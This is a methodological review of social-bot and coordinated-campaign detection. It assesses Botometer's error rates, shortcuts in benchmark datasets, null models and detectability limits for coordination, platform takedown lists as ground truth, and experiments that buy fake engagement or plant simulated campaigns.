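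Another possible reason is that Botometer had already been trained on the American accounts. In April 2018 Gallwitz and Kreil found that it gave 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter a score above 0.5. In May 2019, midway through Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test, the figure was 0.4%. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that Botometer's developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the German result is the better guide to how Botometer performed on accounts it had not been trained on.

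An account's classification also depended on the day. With the 0.76 threshold, 27% of the new bots and 22% of the German bots crossed the threshold at least once in the three months. So did 7.4% of the German politicians, but only 0.6% of the American ones. This was partly because Botometer used recent tweets, so an active account's score changed as it posted. A study that scored every account once would be hard to replicate even with the same accounts and threshold.

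Botometer's makers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated, which is plausible because an office can schedule posts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser rechecked the 27 politicians counted as errors because they had scored above 0.76. They found signs of automation in only one account, whose owner had set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter too. Most of the others had hardly tweeted at all.

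The makers also responded with version 4, which has a separate classifier for each kind of bot (spammers, fake followers and so on), because bots vary more than humans do. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that it performs better, but say that their concerns about other languages, changing scores and what counts as a bot still apply. Yang and colleagues list Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's politician and bot accounts among version 4's training data. Adding them was a sensible way to correct known mistakes, but it meant that nobody could use those accounts to check whether the new version had fixed the problem.

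The makers had also advised against a fixed threshold. Yang and colleagues recommend that researchers label a batch of the accounts they are studying by hand and choose the threshold that works best on it, or at least repeat the analysis with several thresholds. They suggest comparing the distribution of scores between groups instead of counting bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser would not rely on this comparison, since they found that two groups with the same share of bots can have quite different score distributions.

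Labelling a batch by hand offers a way out of the circularity, at least in principle. If a tool flags a share q of all accounts, and the batch gives its recall R and false positive rate F, then

π = (q − F) / (R − F)

This works only if R and F were measured on the same kind of accounts, and with the same version of the tool, as the study they are applied to. Applying Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's rates for German politicians (R = 0.10, F = 0.056) to Keller and Klinger's 9.9% would imply that about 98% of the parties' followers were bots, which is absurd. The rates probably don't transfer because ordinary followers, many of whom rarely tweet, score differently from politicians.

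### Benchmarks that one question can solve

Researchers trained and tested Botometer and its competitors on a shared pool of labelled accounts. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) examined 11 of these benchmark datasets and found 58 papers that used at least one of them. They trained very small decision trees, which classify an account using at most four yes/no questions, and compared them with the best published detectors.

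Checking whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" was enough to separate bots from humans with 98% accuracy on cresci-2017, a widely used benchmark. The humans in that dataset came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who tweeted about earthquakes. The check therefore works only because of how the researchers found the humans, and would be useless on any other group of accounts. On twibot-2020, the best single check was whether the account had Twitter's verification badge. The dataset's creators had automatically labelled every verified account human.

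Hays and colleagues then trained a larger model on all but one of the benchmarks and tested it on the one left out. The last column of the table gives the model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans it classified correctly, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Benchmark | Accuracy of simple rule | Accuracy of best published detector | Balanced accuracy after training on the others |
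|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| yang-2013 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| caverlee-2011 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| twibot-2020 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| gilani-2017 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| rtbust-2019 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

Rules learned from one dataset mostly did not work on the others, which suggests that bots are not simply easy to recognise. The exceptions, including cresci-2017, share accounts with other benchmarks or come from researchers who used similar collection methods. Even spam accounts differed so much between datasets that a small decision tree could identify which of seven datasets a spam account came from with a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with less than 0.15 for guessing. Hays and colleagues conclude that adding more datasets of the same kind, which is how Botometer's makers kept it current, is unlikely to produce a detector that works on new accounts.

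Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) defended the field in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. The group includes Yang and Menczer, who built Botometer. It objects that Hays and colleagues used old datasets, the newest from 2020, and trained tiny classifiers on giveaway signals such as the verification badge. It also objects that they criticised bot detection in general after testing only detectors that learn from labelled individual accounts, which were already known to perform poorly on new data.

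The last objection is fair, since methods that look for groups of similar accounts need a separate test. But it doesn't apply to single-account detectors, the kind most social scientists used. The complaint about the badge is misplaced, because Hays and colleagues say that their rules would make poor detectors. They built the rules to find out whether the benchmarks contain giveaways, and they do. A better objection is that some of their transfer tests used only four facts about each account, such as its number of followers, while Botometer used over 1,000 features. A richer model might transfer better, though Hays and colleagues doubt it.

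### Checking the flagged accounts by hand

To find out how many people a study has mislabeled as bots, someone has to check the accounts on its list. A test on politicians and self-declared bots cannot establish that number. Gallwitz and Kreil say that they asked researchers who had used Botometer for their lists and received one, so they repeated the work of another study themselves.

Gallwitz and Kreil repeated Keller and Klinger's study of German party followers in May 2019, using the same Botometer threshold of 0.76. Botometer flagged 270,572 of 521,991 followers, or 52%, compared with 9.9% in Keller and Klinger's 2017 count. Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the flagged accounts by score, examined every 2,500th by hand, and judged none of these 109 accounts to be a bot. More than 20% of the 109 had tweeted only once, and Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer gave almost the highest possible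 score to any new account after its first tweet. One of the accounts with a single tweet belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017.

The list they did receive came from Dunn and colleagues, who had studied tweets about vaccines and classified 197,971 of about 5.1 million accounts as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled 132 of these, 11 of which no longer existed. Of the remaining 121, they found that 116 were run by people and showed no sign of automation. The other five were automated but harmless, such as a feed of Dutch research jobs. The people included paediatricians and public health researchers. At least two accounts were in the sample because they had shared a viral tweet that was about a sick golden retriever but mentioned vaccinations.

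Cresci and colleagues dispute these checks. They say that Gallwitz and Kreil published no rules for labelling accounts and counted accounts that cross-post through other apps as human. The German sample was only 0.04% of the flagged accounts, and these were not the accounts that Keller and Klinger had studied. Cresci and colleagues also object that the vaccine check left missing accounts out of the count of possible bots.

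Some of this is right, but it changes the result less than it might seem. A sample's reliability depends on how many accounts it contains and hardly at all on its share of the list. If even 3% of the flagged followers had been bots, a sample of 109 would have included at least one about 96% of the time. Gallwitz and Kreil mention eight accounts in the German sample that had posted through a game or another platform. Counting all eight as bots would raise precision from zero to 7%. If all 11 missing accounts in the vaccine sample had been bots, precision there would be 12%.

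The complaint about different accounts is stronger. Gallwitz and Kreil used a later version of Botometer, and Yang and colleagues warn that scores from different versions are usually not comparable. The check therefore shows that a threshold from one study can't be carried over to a later one, but not that Keller and Klinger's 9.9% were people.

Gallwitz and Kreil report similar checks that other researchers made for their own purposes. L. He and colleagues found no bots among 500 accounts from a debate about masks, but Botometer flagged 29 of them (5.8%). Poddar and colleagues checked 68 accounts that Botometer had flagged in a sample of 675 and found one that was automated. The 5.8% rate is close to the false positive rate for German politicians in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test, which makes it harder to blame the results on hostile labelling.

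Gallwitz and Kreil also conclude that they have yet to see one credible malicious social bot, and that the best guess for the number among the German parties' followers is zero. This goes further than their evidence because it assumes that Botometer did at least as well as chance on these followers. A tool that gave top scores to people who had tweeted once may have done worse. The botnet of 1,140 accounts that posted ChatGPT-written cryptocurrency scams, discovered later, comes close to what they said nobody had shown, though its aim was to make money rather than sway public opinion.

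### Detectors after Botometer

In February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access to the interface researchers used to collect tweets. WIRED's *Twitter’s API crackdown will hit more than just bots* (2023) reported that this would cut many of them off from Twitter's data. An opinion piece in The Hill that May said the Botometer team expected the tool to stop working within days. Its successor, Botometer X, mainly looks up old scores. These rely on data collected before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API* from OSoMe, the Indiana University observatory that runs it. Users can get new scores only if they supply the data themselves, according to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*.

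As a result, recent detectors still learn from old accounts. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* compares Botometer's version 4 with a new method that uses 20 features measuring how much an account's habits change over time. Botometer did better, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.91, while the new method scored 0.86 on both. The labels date from 2017 to 2020, and about 43% of the accounts were bots. If Botometer's precision and recall are for the bots alone, they imply a false positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, on a platform where 5% of accounts were bots, about half of the accounts Botometer flagged would be people.

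Giroux, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2025) report in *Unmasking Social Bots* that detectors often label the same account differently and provide no measure of their uncertainty. Meng, Wang and Peng found in *Navigating Ambiguities* that detection methods used in communication research often do not match the kind of bot under study.

In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors in conditions closer to real use. They trained on 13 older datasets and tested on two newer ones, twibot-2020 and Fox-2023 (which contains the ChatGPT botnet). Their method uses a language model to summarise each account's posts, then trains a smaller model to ignore clues that reveal which dataset an account came from. It reached 82% accuracy on the two test sets combined. Older methods did much worse, as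 did language models given only the account's details and a question. Of these language models, GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, was right 47% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2 60%. The researchers did not test the largest commercial models.

The new method's accuracy differed widely between the test sets, which the combined figure doesn't show. On twibot-2020 it was about 80% accurate. Hays and colleagues' rule, which checks only the verification badge, scored 82% on the same benchmark, though it had the advantage of learning from it. On Fox-2023 the new method reached 96%, which seems encouraging for detecting bots that use language models. However, *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports that existing detectors lose accuracy on such accounts because most rely on language patterns or isolated features of the content.

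The 96% may overstate how well the detector works. According to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, the humans in the botnet dataset came from four older collections, three of which are among the 13 that Qiao and colleagues trained on. Unless they removed the duplicates, their detector had already been trained on many of the humans in the test. Even if they did remove them, the humans come from collections made in 2019 or earlier and the bots from the time of ChatGPT, so any change on Twitter in between would help the detector separate them.

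*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that benchmarks with randomly chosen humans inflate detectors' measured performance, and recommends including harmless users who post as often as bots do. Detectors tested this way would have to distinguish bots from people by something other than posting frequency.

Detectors can also look for paid human operators, often called trolls, who may use no software. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, modelled how 12,064 Reddit users behaved, such as whether they started threads or replied to others, and ignored what they wrote. Reddit had linked 99 of the accounts to Russia's Internet Research Agency. The behavioural model scored 94.9% on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives trolls and ordinary users equal weight, while a text-based model scored 91.2%. After only three actions by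 each user, the best behavioural model scored 91.4% and the text model 74.2%, partly because trolls tended to open several threads at once while new users usually began by replying.

These results do not depend on wording, which operators can now change easily with a language model. However, all 99 trolls worked for one organisation between 2015 and 2018, so the test does not show that the method would detect another organisation's trolls. Most of the 99 almost exclusively started threads or commented directly on them, but 18 behaved much more like ordinary users.

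## Statistical tests of whether accounts are coordinated

Coordination detectors compare accounts with one another instead of scoring each one alone. To judge whether two accounts have too many posts, links or hashtags in common, researchers must estimate how many independent users would have in common. Different reasonable estimates can lead to opposite conclusions about the same accounts.

### From shared posts to clusters

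Researchers usually begin with one type of action, such as reposting, using hashtags or sharing links. They count how often each account acted on each post, hashtag or link, which gives every account a long row of counts, mostly zeros.

Sharing a popular item means little, so they give rare items more weight. The usual method, borrowed from text search, is TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency). Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, multiply each count by

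ln(1 + N/n)

where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a hashtag that 500 of them use has a weight of 1.10, and one that only 10 use has a weight of 4.62.

The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their weighted rows. It is 0 if they share no items and 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions. Suppose two accounts each used the popular hashtag three times, and each used a different rare hashtag once. Weighting lowers their similarity from 0.90 to 0.34.

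Researchers then keep the most similar pairs, link them into a network and treat each cluster of linked accounts as a possible campaign. *Israel-Hamas War on X* compared accounts by whom they reposted and by their hashtags, links, wording and images, and kept the most similar 1 in 100,000 pairs. All of these pairs were similar in whom they reposted or in their wording. Dropping clusters of fewer than six accounts left about 540 accounts.

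A cut-off that selects the most similar 1 in 100,000 pairs of accounts would select pairs even if every account had acted independently, and some of those pairs would probably form clusters.

### Busy accounts overlap by chance

Researchers use a null model to estimate how similar accounts would look if they acted independently. Silva and colleagues list every use of an item as a row with two columns, the account and the item, and then shuffle the item column. This preserves each account's activity and each item's popularity but randomizes which accounts used which items. For each combination of activity levels, they approximate this shuffle with 100,000 random draws. A pair's p-value is the share of draws that are at least as similar as the real pair, so a small p-value means chance would rarely produce so much overlap.

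They applied this to hashtags in a Cuban operation that Twitter had removed. Two pairs of accounts had almost the same similarity, about 0.74, but the less active pair had a p-value below 0.01 and the more active pair had one above 0.9. The more active pair therefore overlapped less than most random pairs that post as much.

Under this null model, two accounts that each use hashtags ten times have a median similarity of about 0.2. For two accounts that each use them 500 times, the median is above 0.9. A fixed cut-off of 0.7 would therefore flag the typical pair of very heavy users, whether they are hired operators or fans.

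Of about 800,000 linked pairs, fewer than 1% had a p-value below 0.01. About 1% of independent pairs would have one that low, so even these pairs may be coincidences. Silva and colleagues therefore combine evidence by multiplying each pair's p-values for reposts, hashtags and links, then multiplying the results across all of an account's partners. Of the eight ways of combining evidence they tried, this one did best on average.

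Silva and colleagues tested their method on data from *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024). The data cover 26 operations that Twitter removed and attributed to state actors, with between 5 and 3,658 accounts each. They also include about 303,000 control accounts that had used the same hashtags as an operation on the same days. Nine operations had enough activity for the method, and the AUC averaged about 0.75 across them.

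| Operation | Accounts in the operation | Operation accounts scored | Control accounts scored | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 578 | 475 | 104 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 503 | 428 | 1,505 | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 786 | 227 | 358 | 0.93 |
| UAE | 3,658 | 2,822 | 450 | 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 210 | 173 | 113 | 0.76 |
| China 1 | 699 | 124 | 1,106 | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 2,519 | 227 | 283 | 0.63 |
| Iran 1 | 660 | 313 | 416 | 0.60 |
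| Iran 6 | 209 | 148 | 700 | 0.34 |

The last result is worse than guessing, since a randomly chosen control account looked more coordinated than a randomly chosen account from that Iranian operation about two times in three. This may be partly because the null model ignores topics and communities, which can make control accounts with a shared interest look coordinated.

The test was also easier than real use would be. Silva and colleagues scored only accounts with enough activity, which kept about half of the operations' accounts but under 4% of the controls. As a result, about half of the scored accounts belonged to an operation, a far higher base rate than on a real platform.

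### Choosing a time window

Silva and colleagues do not consider when accounts act. Many other detectors link two accounts only if they act on the same item within a set time window. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested seven windows, from ten seconds to a day, on 14 of the labelled operations. They linked accounts that reposted the same post within the window, grouped them with a standard clustering algorithm and checked what share of each group belonged to the operation.

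Short time windows isolated the operations whose accounts acted at nearly the same time. In the joint Egypt and UAE campaign, groups made up mostly of operation accounts appeared in over 80% of even the short windows. The Armenian campaign and one of the Venezuelan ones almost never showed up in them. Longer windows revealed more campaigns, but the groups increasingly mixed operation accounts with ordinary users who had reposted the same content.

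Longer windows also produced far more groups. In the data for an operation attributed to Qatar, the average number of groups rose from under two with ten-second windows to 526 with one-day windows. The operation had 29 accounts, so on average at least 497 of those groups contained no operation account. The study's precision figures by window length don't reflect this problem, because they cover only windows in which operation accounts formed the majority of at least one group. A group's cohesion, meaning how often its members reposted the same things, did not reliably indicate whether it belonged to the operation.

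Panayiotou and colleagues call the length of the time window "not a neutral implementation detail", but an analyst facing a new campaign has no good way to choose it. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, point out that researchers can search for the best window only if they already have labelled accounts. They instead give each shared action less weight the further apart in time the two accounts acted.

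### How strong the signal has to be

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, also do without a window, and they ask when anyone could detect a coordinated group at all. For each pair of accounts and each item that both acted on, they measure the average time from one account's action to the other's next one. They then redraw the times at random and see how often the random gaps are as short as the real ones. Combining the results for all shared items gives the pair a p-value, which they turn into a score:

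score = −ln(p) − 1

Independent pairs score 0 on average. The signal strength of a coordinated group, μ, is the average score of its pairs. If the scores of n accounts fill a table with n rows and n columns, a group of k accounts is a block of slightly raised values hidden somewhere in it. Mathematicians have studied how strong such a block must be before anyone can detect it. For groups that are small relative to the population, the two main limits are approximately

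undetectable if μ < √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1))

easy if μ ≥ √n / (k − 1)

For 100 coordinated accounts among 10,000, the limits are 0.31 and 1.01. Below 0.31, the group is undetectable, meaning that for any test, the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to at least 0.34. Above 1.01, a fast algorithm can detect the group. Between the two limits, the standard fast methods fail. An exhaustive search would work from about 0.43, but it would have to check roughly 10^242 possible groups of 100.

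These signals are weak for any one pair. The typical (geometric mean) p-value is 0.37 for independent pairs, 0.27 at the lower limit and 0.13 at the upper limit. The 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, of which 4,950 are within the group. At the upper limit, about 500 of the group's pairs would have a p-value below 0.01, but so would about 500,000 pairs of independent accounts. Flagging every pair below that threshold would be wrong about 999 times in 1,000. The group can be detected only because its raised scores all involve the same 100 accounts.

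Smaller groups and larger populations make the problem harder, as the formulas show.

| Coordinated accounts | All accounts | Undetectable below | Easy above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| 35 | 10,000 | 0.58 | 2.94 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.43 | 10.1 |

Searching a million accounts instead of 10,000 raises the upper limit tenfold but the lower limit by less than 50%. This is a good reason to narrow a search to one topic or one set of leads before running statistical tests.

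Combining types of action should lower both limits. If a group coordinates equally in M independent types, the limits fall by a factor of √M, so four types would halve them. The gain was smaller in the 26 labelled operations because most pairs of accounts acted together in only one type, and different members of an operation coordinated in different ways. The formulas also assume a single uniform group and independent scores. They apply only to detecting whether a group exists, and identifying its members is at least as hard.

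### Four versions of chance

The p-values depend on how the researcher redraws the times, and Iannucci and colleagues compared four null models for doing this. Suppose two people both repost a news story at five past eight on a Monday. The uniform-modality model spreads each account's reposts evenly over the whole period of the data, so the match looks improbable. The uniform-account model does the same within the period when each account was active. The account-activity model keeps the date and redraws the hour from the account's habits, so two people who always post at breakfast no longer stand out. The item-virality model redraws the times from those at which all accounts reposted that story, so the pair looks ordinary if everyone reposted it within the hour.

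They applied the models to 199 cases. Most cases covered one operation and one type of action, and the rest pooled all seven types. In each case they checked whether the signal was in the easy range. They also ran an algorithm that searches for the block of raised scores, and told it how many operation accounts to look for. The table shows how often the algorithm found a group denser than expected by chance, and how often that group contained more operation accounts than a random selection would.

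| Null model | Timing that counts as chance | Easy cases | No measurable signal | Dense group found | Group matched the operation better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | Only the overall period | 84% | 0% | 93% | 67% |
| Uniform-account | Each account's active period | 81% | under 1% | 96% | 73% |
| Account-activity | Each account's dates and usual hours | 54% | 9% | 94% | 56% |
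| Item-virality | How fast each item spread | 36% | 50% | 93% | 46% |

The share of easy cases falls from 84% to 36%, although the accounts and posts stay the same. Some of this drop occurs because the control accounts are only a sample. Many posts and links therefore have exactly two users in the data, which leaves the item-virality model with nothing to compare them with.

The algorithm found dense groups in almost every case, including cases where it did not recover the operation. Under the account-activity model, 51 cases had a signal below the detection limit. The algorithm still found a significantly dense group in 46 of them, and in the typical case that group contained essentially none of the operation's accounts.

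When the researchers pooled all seven types of action, most operations counted as easy, but the median precision of the groups they found was only 4% to 22%, depending on the null model. These groups were mostly control accounts and were typically 1.5 to 3.8 times as synchronised as the operation, so an analyst without labels would have mistaken them for the campaign.

### Whose habits count as ordinary

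Statistics can settle part of the choice between null models. If a model describes independent behavior correctly, p-values for pairs of control accounts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two uniform models fail this check badly, and the account-activity model comes much closer. But the uniform models separate the operations from the controls most clearly. A more realistic model can count coordination as independent behavior. If operators work the same office shift, the model can treat their shared hours as habit. If a network reposts a story in a burst, the model can treat the burst as part of the story's normal spread.

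The choice of baseline also depends on values. When a union asks its members to share a post at noon, the uniform models make the members look tightly coordinated, while under the item-virality model most of the effect disappears. Choosing between the models requires deciding whether answering a call to action is ordinary behavior that a detector should ignore. Better data would not settle this, because nobody disputes what the members did. Fans, activists and religious communities post in unison more than most users do, so a baseline that treats synchrony as suspicious puts more of them at risk of a false accusation.

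Researchers face a similar choice when they combine types of action. They can count accounts as coordinated if they act alike in any one way, or only if they act alike in every way. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loose rule catches more groups and the strict one leaves only the most tightly coordinated users. The paper adds that whether coordination is harmful is "often subjective and context-dependent".

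Researchers can at least report results under several null models. The four null models agreed on whether a case was easy, hard or undetectable for only 22% of cases with a single type of action, and for 65% of operations when all types of action were pooled. A conclusion that holds under all four deserves more trust than one that depends on the choice of null model.

A test can also start with the outcome. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, first test whether a product's ratings differ from their expected distribution, then identify which accounts keep appearing on products whose ratings do. This avoids defining normal synchrony but requires defining normal ratings. They say that a distorted distribution does not by itself establish coordination or intent.

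### A claim of cooperation between states

Comparison with control accounts can overturn a finding of coordination. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations*, studied about 84,000 accounts that Twitter had tied to state-backed operations. They reported "intentional, strategic interaction amongst thirteen different states", with case studies of Cuba with Venezuela and of Russia with Iran. Their evidence was that accounts from different states reposted, mentioned and replied to each other and used the same hashtags. However, they assumed that all such interactions were coordinated. Ordinary users also use some of the shared hashtags, such as #openfollow, to ask for followers.

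Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, checked whether ordinary users behave the same way, using the 26 labelled operations and their control accounts. They scored each account's reposts and replies, giving the highest scores to fairly inactive accounts that direct much of their activity at a small foreign campaign. They also compared accounts by the posts, links and hashtags they shared, their wording, and their reposts made within ten seconds of the original. They then tested whether operation accounts from two states scored higher than those states' control accounts.

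None of the 197 tests gave a significant result. The accounts attributed to Egypt and the UAE had seemed closely connected to those attributed to Qatar in the totals alone, but when compared with the controls, the p-values were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies.

This does not rule out cooperation between states. The labelled data include no operations from six of Wang and colleagues' thirteen states, among them Serbia, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. The tests also compare whole populations of accounts, so they could miss a handful that cooperated across borders. But the data cover both of Wang and colleagues' case studies, and everything Pantè and colleagues found there was also done by ordinary users in the same conversations.

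### How much of the amplified content was misleading

Some people may accept wrongly flagging some groups if most coordinated amplification spreads falsehoods. *Israel-Hamas War on X* tested that premise on its 11 clusters by asking GPT-5.2, a language model, which of the 191 posts reposted by at least five accounts in the same cluster were misleading. The model labeled 12 as misleading, about 6%, and one researcher checked those 12 against outside evidence.

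Six of the 12 blamed Israel for the explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital or treated deleted posts as proof of its guilt, although independent investigations disagree about the cause. Five claimed that Al Jazeera had staged footage of dead bodies, using a clip from a 2013 student protest in Egypt. One said that a woman abducted by Hamas was alive in a Gaza hospital, but she had died.

All 12 came from three clusters. Other clusters promoted a Quaker lobbying group's petition for a ceasefire, peace messages from the Ahmadiyya Muslim community, and an appeal for satellite internet in Gaza.

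The 6% figure is rough. It may be too low, because the study reports no human check of the 179 posts that the model passed, and the count leaves out clusters that pasted identical text instead of reposting, one of which spread the hospital claim. It may also be too high, because half of the 12 posts counted as misleading concern a disputed event, and a stricter definition might exclude them.

In the study's simulations, removing the 30 accounts that had most often reposted the misleading posts cut those reposts by 37%. Removing the 30 most active amplifiers overall cut them by much less and did not fully stop the coordinated reposting of any of the 12 posts. So a platform that wanted to reduce false claims would have had to identify the claims first.

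The share of misleading posts does not show how many clusters were inauthentic. The study describes four clusters as consistent with open organising and four as more suggestive of inauthentic activity, and puts the other three in neither group. If those judgements are right, between four and seven of the 11 were inauthentic, a precision of 36% to 64%. The judgements are uncertain. For example, a known organisation openly ran the ceasefire petition, but the accounts that pasted its text posted almost nothing else of their own, and the study suggests that a network of automated reposting accounts may have promoted it.

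### Scoring detectors on platforms' own takedowns

Silva, Panayiotou, Iannucci and their colleagues all measured success by agreement with Twitter's list of removed accounts. Suppose a detector flags 100 accounts and 60 of them are on the list, which gives a precision of 60% by the usual calculation. If the other 40 are operators whom the platform missed, the true figure could be 100%. If they are genuine users, and the platform also removed 20 of the 60 by mistake, the true figure is 40%. A detector therefore scores higher when it repeats the platform's mistakes and lower when it finds accounts the platform overlooked. Seckin and colleagues give the example of a spammer who promotes cryptocurrency with a hashtag that an operation also used. The spammer's accounts would be among the controls, so a detector that caught them would score lower.

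The circularity is only partial, because Twitter could also use login records that outsiders lack. But if Twitter found some operations because their accounts posted in unison, detectors that look for unison will do well on those operations as a result of how Twitter found them.

The list may also favour operations that were easy to catch. In Iannucci and colleagues' test, the crudest null models recovered the operations best, which suggests that the accounts were not imitating ordinary users' daily rhythms. The researchers suggest that Twitter may have missed the operations that hid better, or that the data collection may have created the difference.

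Part of what the detectors pick up may be a difference in how much of each account's history the researchers had. Seckin and colleagues have the complete timelines of operation accounts, which often run for years, but at most 100 posts from each control account, all from days when the operation was active. Two reposts a minute apart are much more surprising when the uniform-account model spreads an account's actions over several years than when it spreads them over a single day. The labels also cover everything an account ever posted, including posts from before someone hijacked it for a campaign.

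The scores are modest, even with help that an analyst facing a new campaign would not have. Iannucci and colleagues' algorithm reached a median F1 of 0.40 with its best null model, but it was given the number of accounts to look for. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues compared 20 earlier methods on the same 26 operations, and the best reached 0.39 when only the cluster that best matched the labels was counted.

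The labelled operations end in 2020, and researchers have had little chance to collect newer ones with matching controls since Twitter ended free access. If they simulate a campaign, they know every account that took part without relying on a platform's list, but the simulation may not resemble a real operation.

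## Experiments that plant fake accounts or simulated campaigns

Some researchers plant their own fake accounts on live platforms and count how many survive. This measures misses, but the researchers can't see how many genuine users the platform removed in the same weeks. Others plant a campaign in stored messages or on a simulated platform and run their own detectors on the data. They can count both misses and wrongful flags, but only among the accounts in that data.

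### Buying fake engagement

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research group in Riga, has tested platforms since 2019 by paying companies that sell fake likes, comments, views and followers. Gizmodo reported that the centre spent €300 on engagement for 105 posts in the first round, and that about 80% of the engagement was still online four weeks later. In 2020 the centre bought some of the engagement for posts by US senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Murphy, according to The Star's *Social media manipulation affects even US senators* (2020). It now buys engagement only for non-political posts.

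*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025. The team registered 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 posts and ordered engagement from ten sellers. About 30,000 accounts delivered roughly 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views. After four weeks, the team checked how much of this engagement was still online, and after five weeks, it checked how many of the accounts the platforms had removed.

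| Platform | Fake accounts removed, 2025 | Engagement still online, 2020 | Engagement still online, 2024 | Engagement still online, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 74% | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 97% | 79% | 56% |
| VKontakte | 96% | not tested | 99% | 70% |
| Facebook | 39% | 97% | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 92% | 99% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 100% | 100% | 68% or 83% |
| Bluesky | 55% | not tested | not tested | 100% |

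For TikTok in 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give 83% in their text and 68% in a table.

On average, platforms removed 50% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. The average gives every platform equal weight, so VKontakte, a Russian network, pulls it up. Without VKontakte it is 43%, still a large improvement. In earlier rounds, NATO StratCom COE (2023) found that no platform had improved between 2021 and 2022.

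Platforms do not always remove a fake account's engagement when they remove the account. VKontakte removed nearly all the fake accounts but left 70% of their engagement in place, and Bluesky removed over half the accounts but none of the engagement. The inflated like counts that remain can keep misleading readers. User reports made little difference, as no platform removed more than a quarter of the sample of fake accounts that the team reported. TikTok removed fake engagement from the posts the team pointed out but left it on the others.

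These figures cover cheap commercial fakes, most of which promote cryptocurrency scams and other non-political material. They are less informative about covert political networks, whose operators often take more care.

The centre's design includes no genuine accounts, so a platform could improve its score by removing accounts recklessly. Suppose 5% of a platform's accounts are fake and it removes 96% of them. If it also removes 0.1% of genuine accounts, 98% of its removals are correct, but if it removes 5% of them, only about half are. It would score 96% in both cases. This matters most for VKontakte, because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues say that the platform's result could fit with broader efforts to strengthen digital control, though their experiment cannot establish the cause. Researchers could partly measure wrongful removals by also following the accounts of genuine volunteers, including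 some who post together openly.

### Bots that posted the word "test"

*Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether eight platforms stop scripted accounts. The team created accounts by hand and had a script log in and post. For ethical reasons the bots interacted with nobody, and they posted little besides the word "test". The script succeeded on all eight platforms, though Facebook and Instagram each suspended three of the team's accounts before a fourth got through. No platform acted against the posts in the following weeks.

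Radivojevic and colleagues conclude that every platform failed to detect and prevent the bots. This is too harsh on Facebook and Instagram, which stopped three attempts out of four, and on Reddit, where the bot broke no rule. A bot that posts "test" and talks to nobody hardly deceives anyone, so leaving it alone is not necessarily a mistake. With one surviving bot per platform, the study shows that scripted posting was possible but not how often platforms would stop it.

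The closest later test was part of the NATO centre's 2025 round. After the initial setup, an automated workflow wrote posts with GPT-4o, generated images and videos of a fictional persona, and published them on all seven platforms without human involvement. In a separate test, Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended automatically created accounts, but the team automated account creation on four other platforms.

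### Planting a campaign among Telegram channels

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, counted both missed detections and false positives. They collected about 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025, a fifth of them about the conflicts in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They then added 5, 10 or 20 invented channels with posts written by a language model. Each one imitated the voice of a real channel and commented on the day's news, but also pushed a made-up claim, such as a rumour that a new humanitarian corridor would open. The researchers published none of these posts on Telegram.

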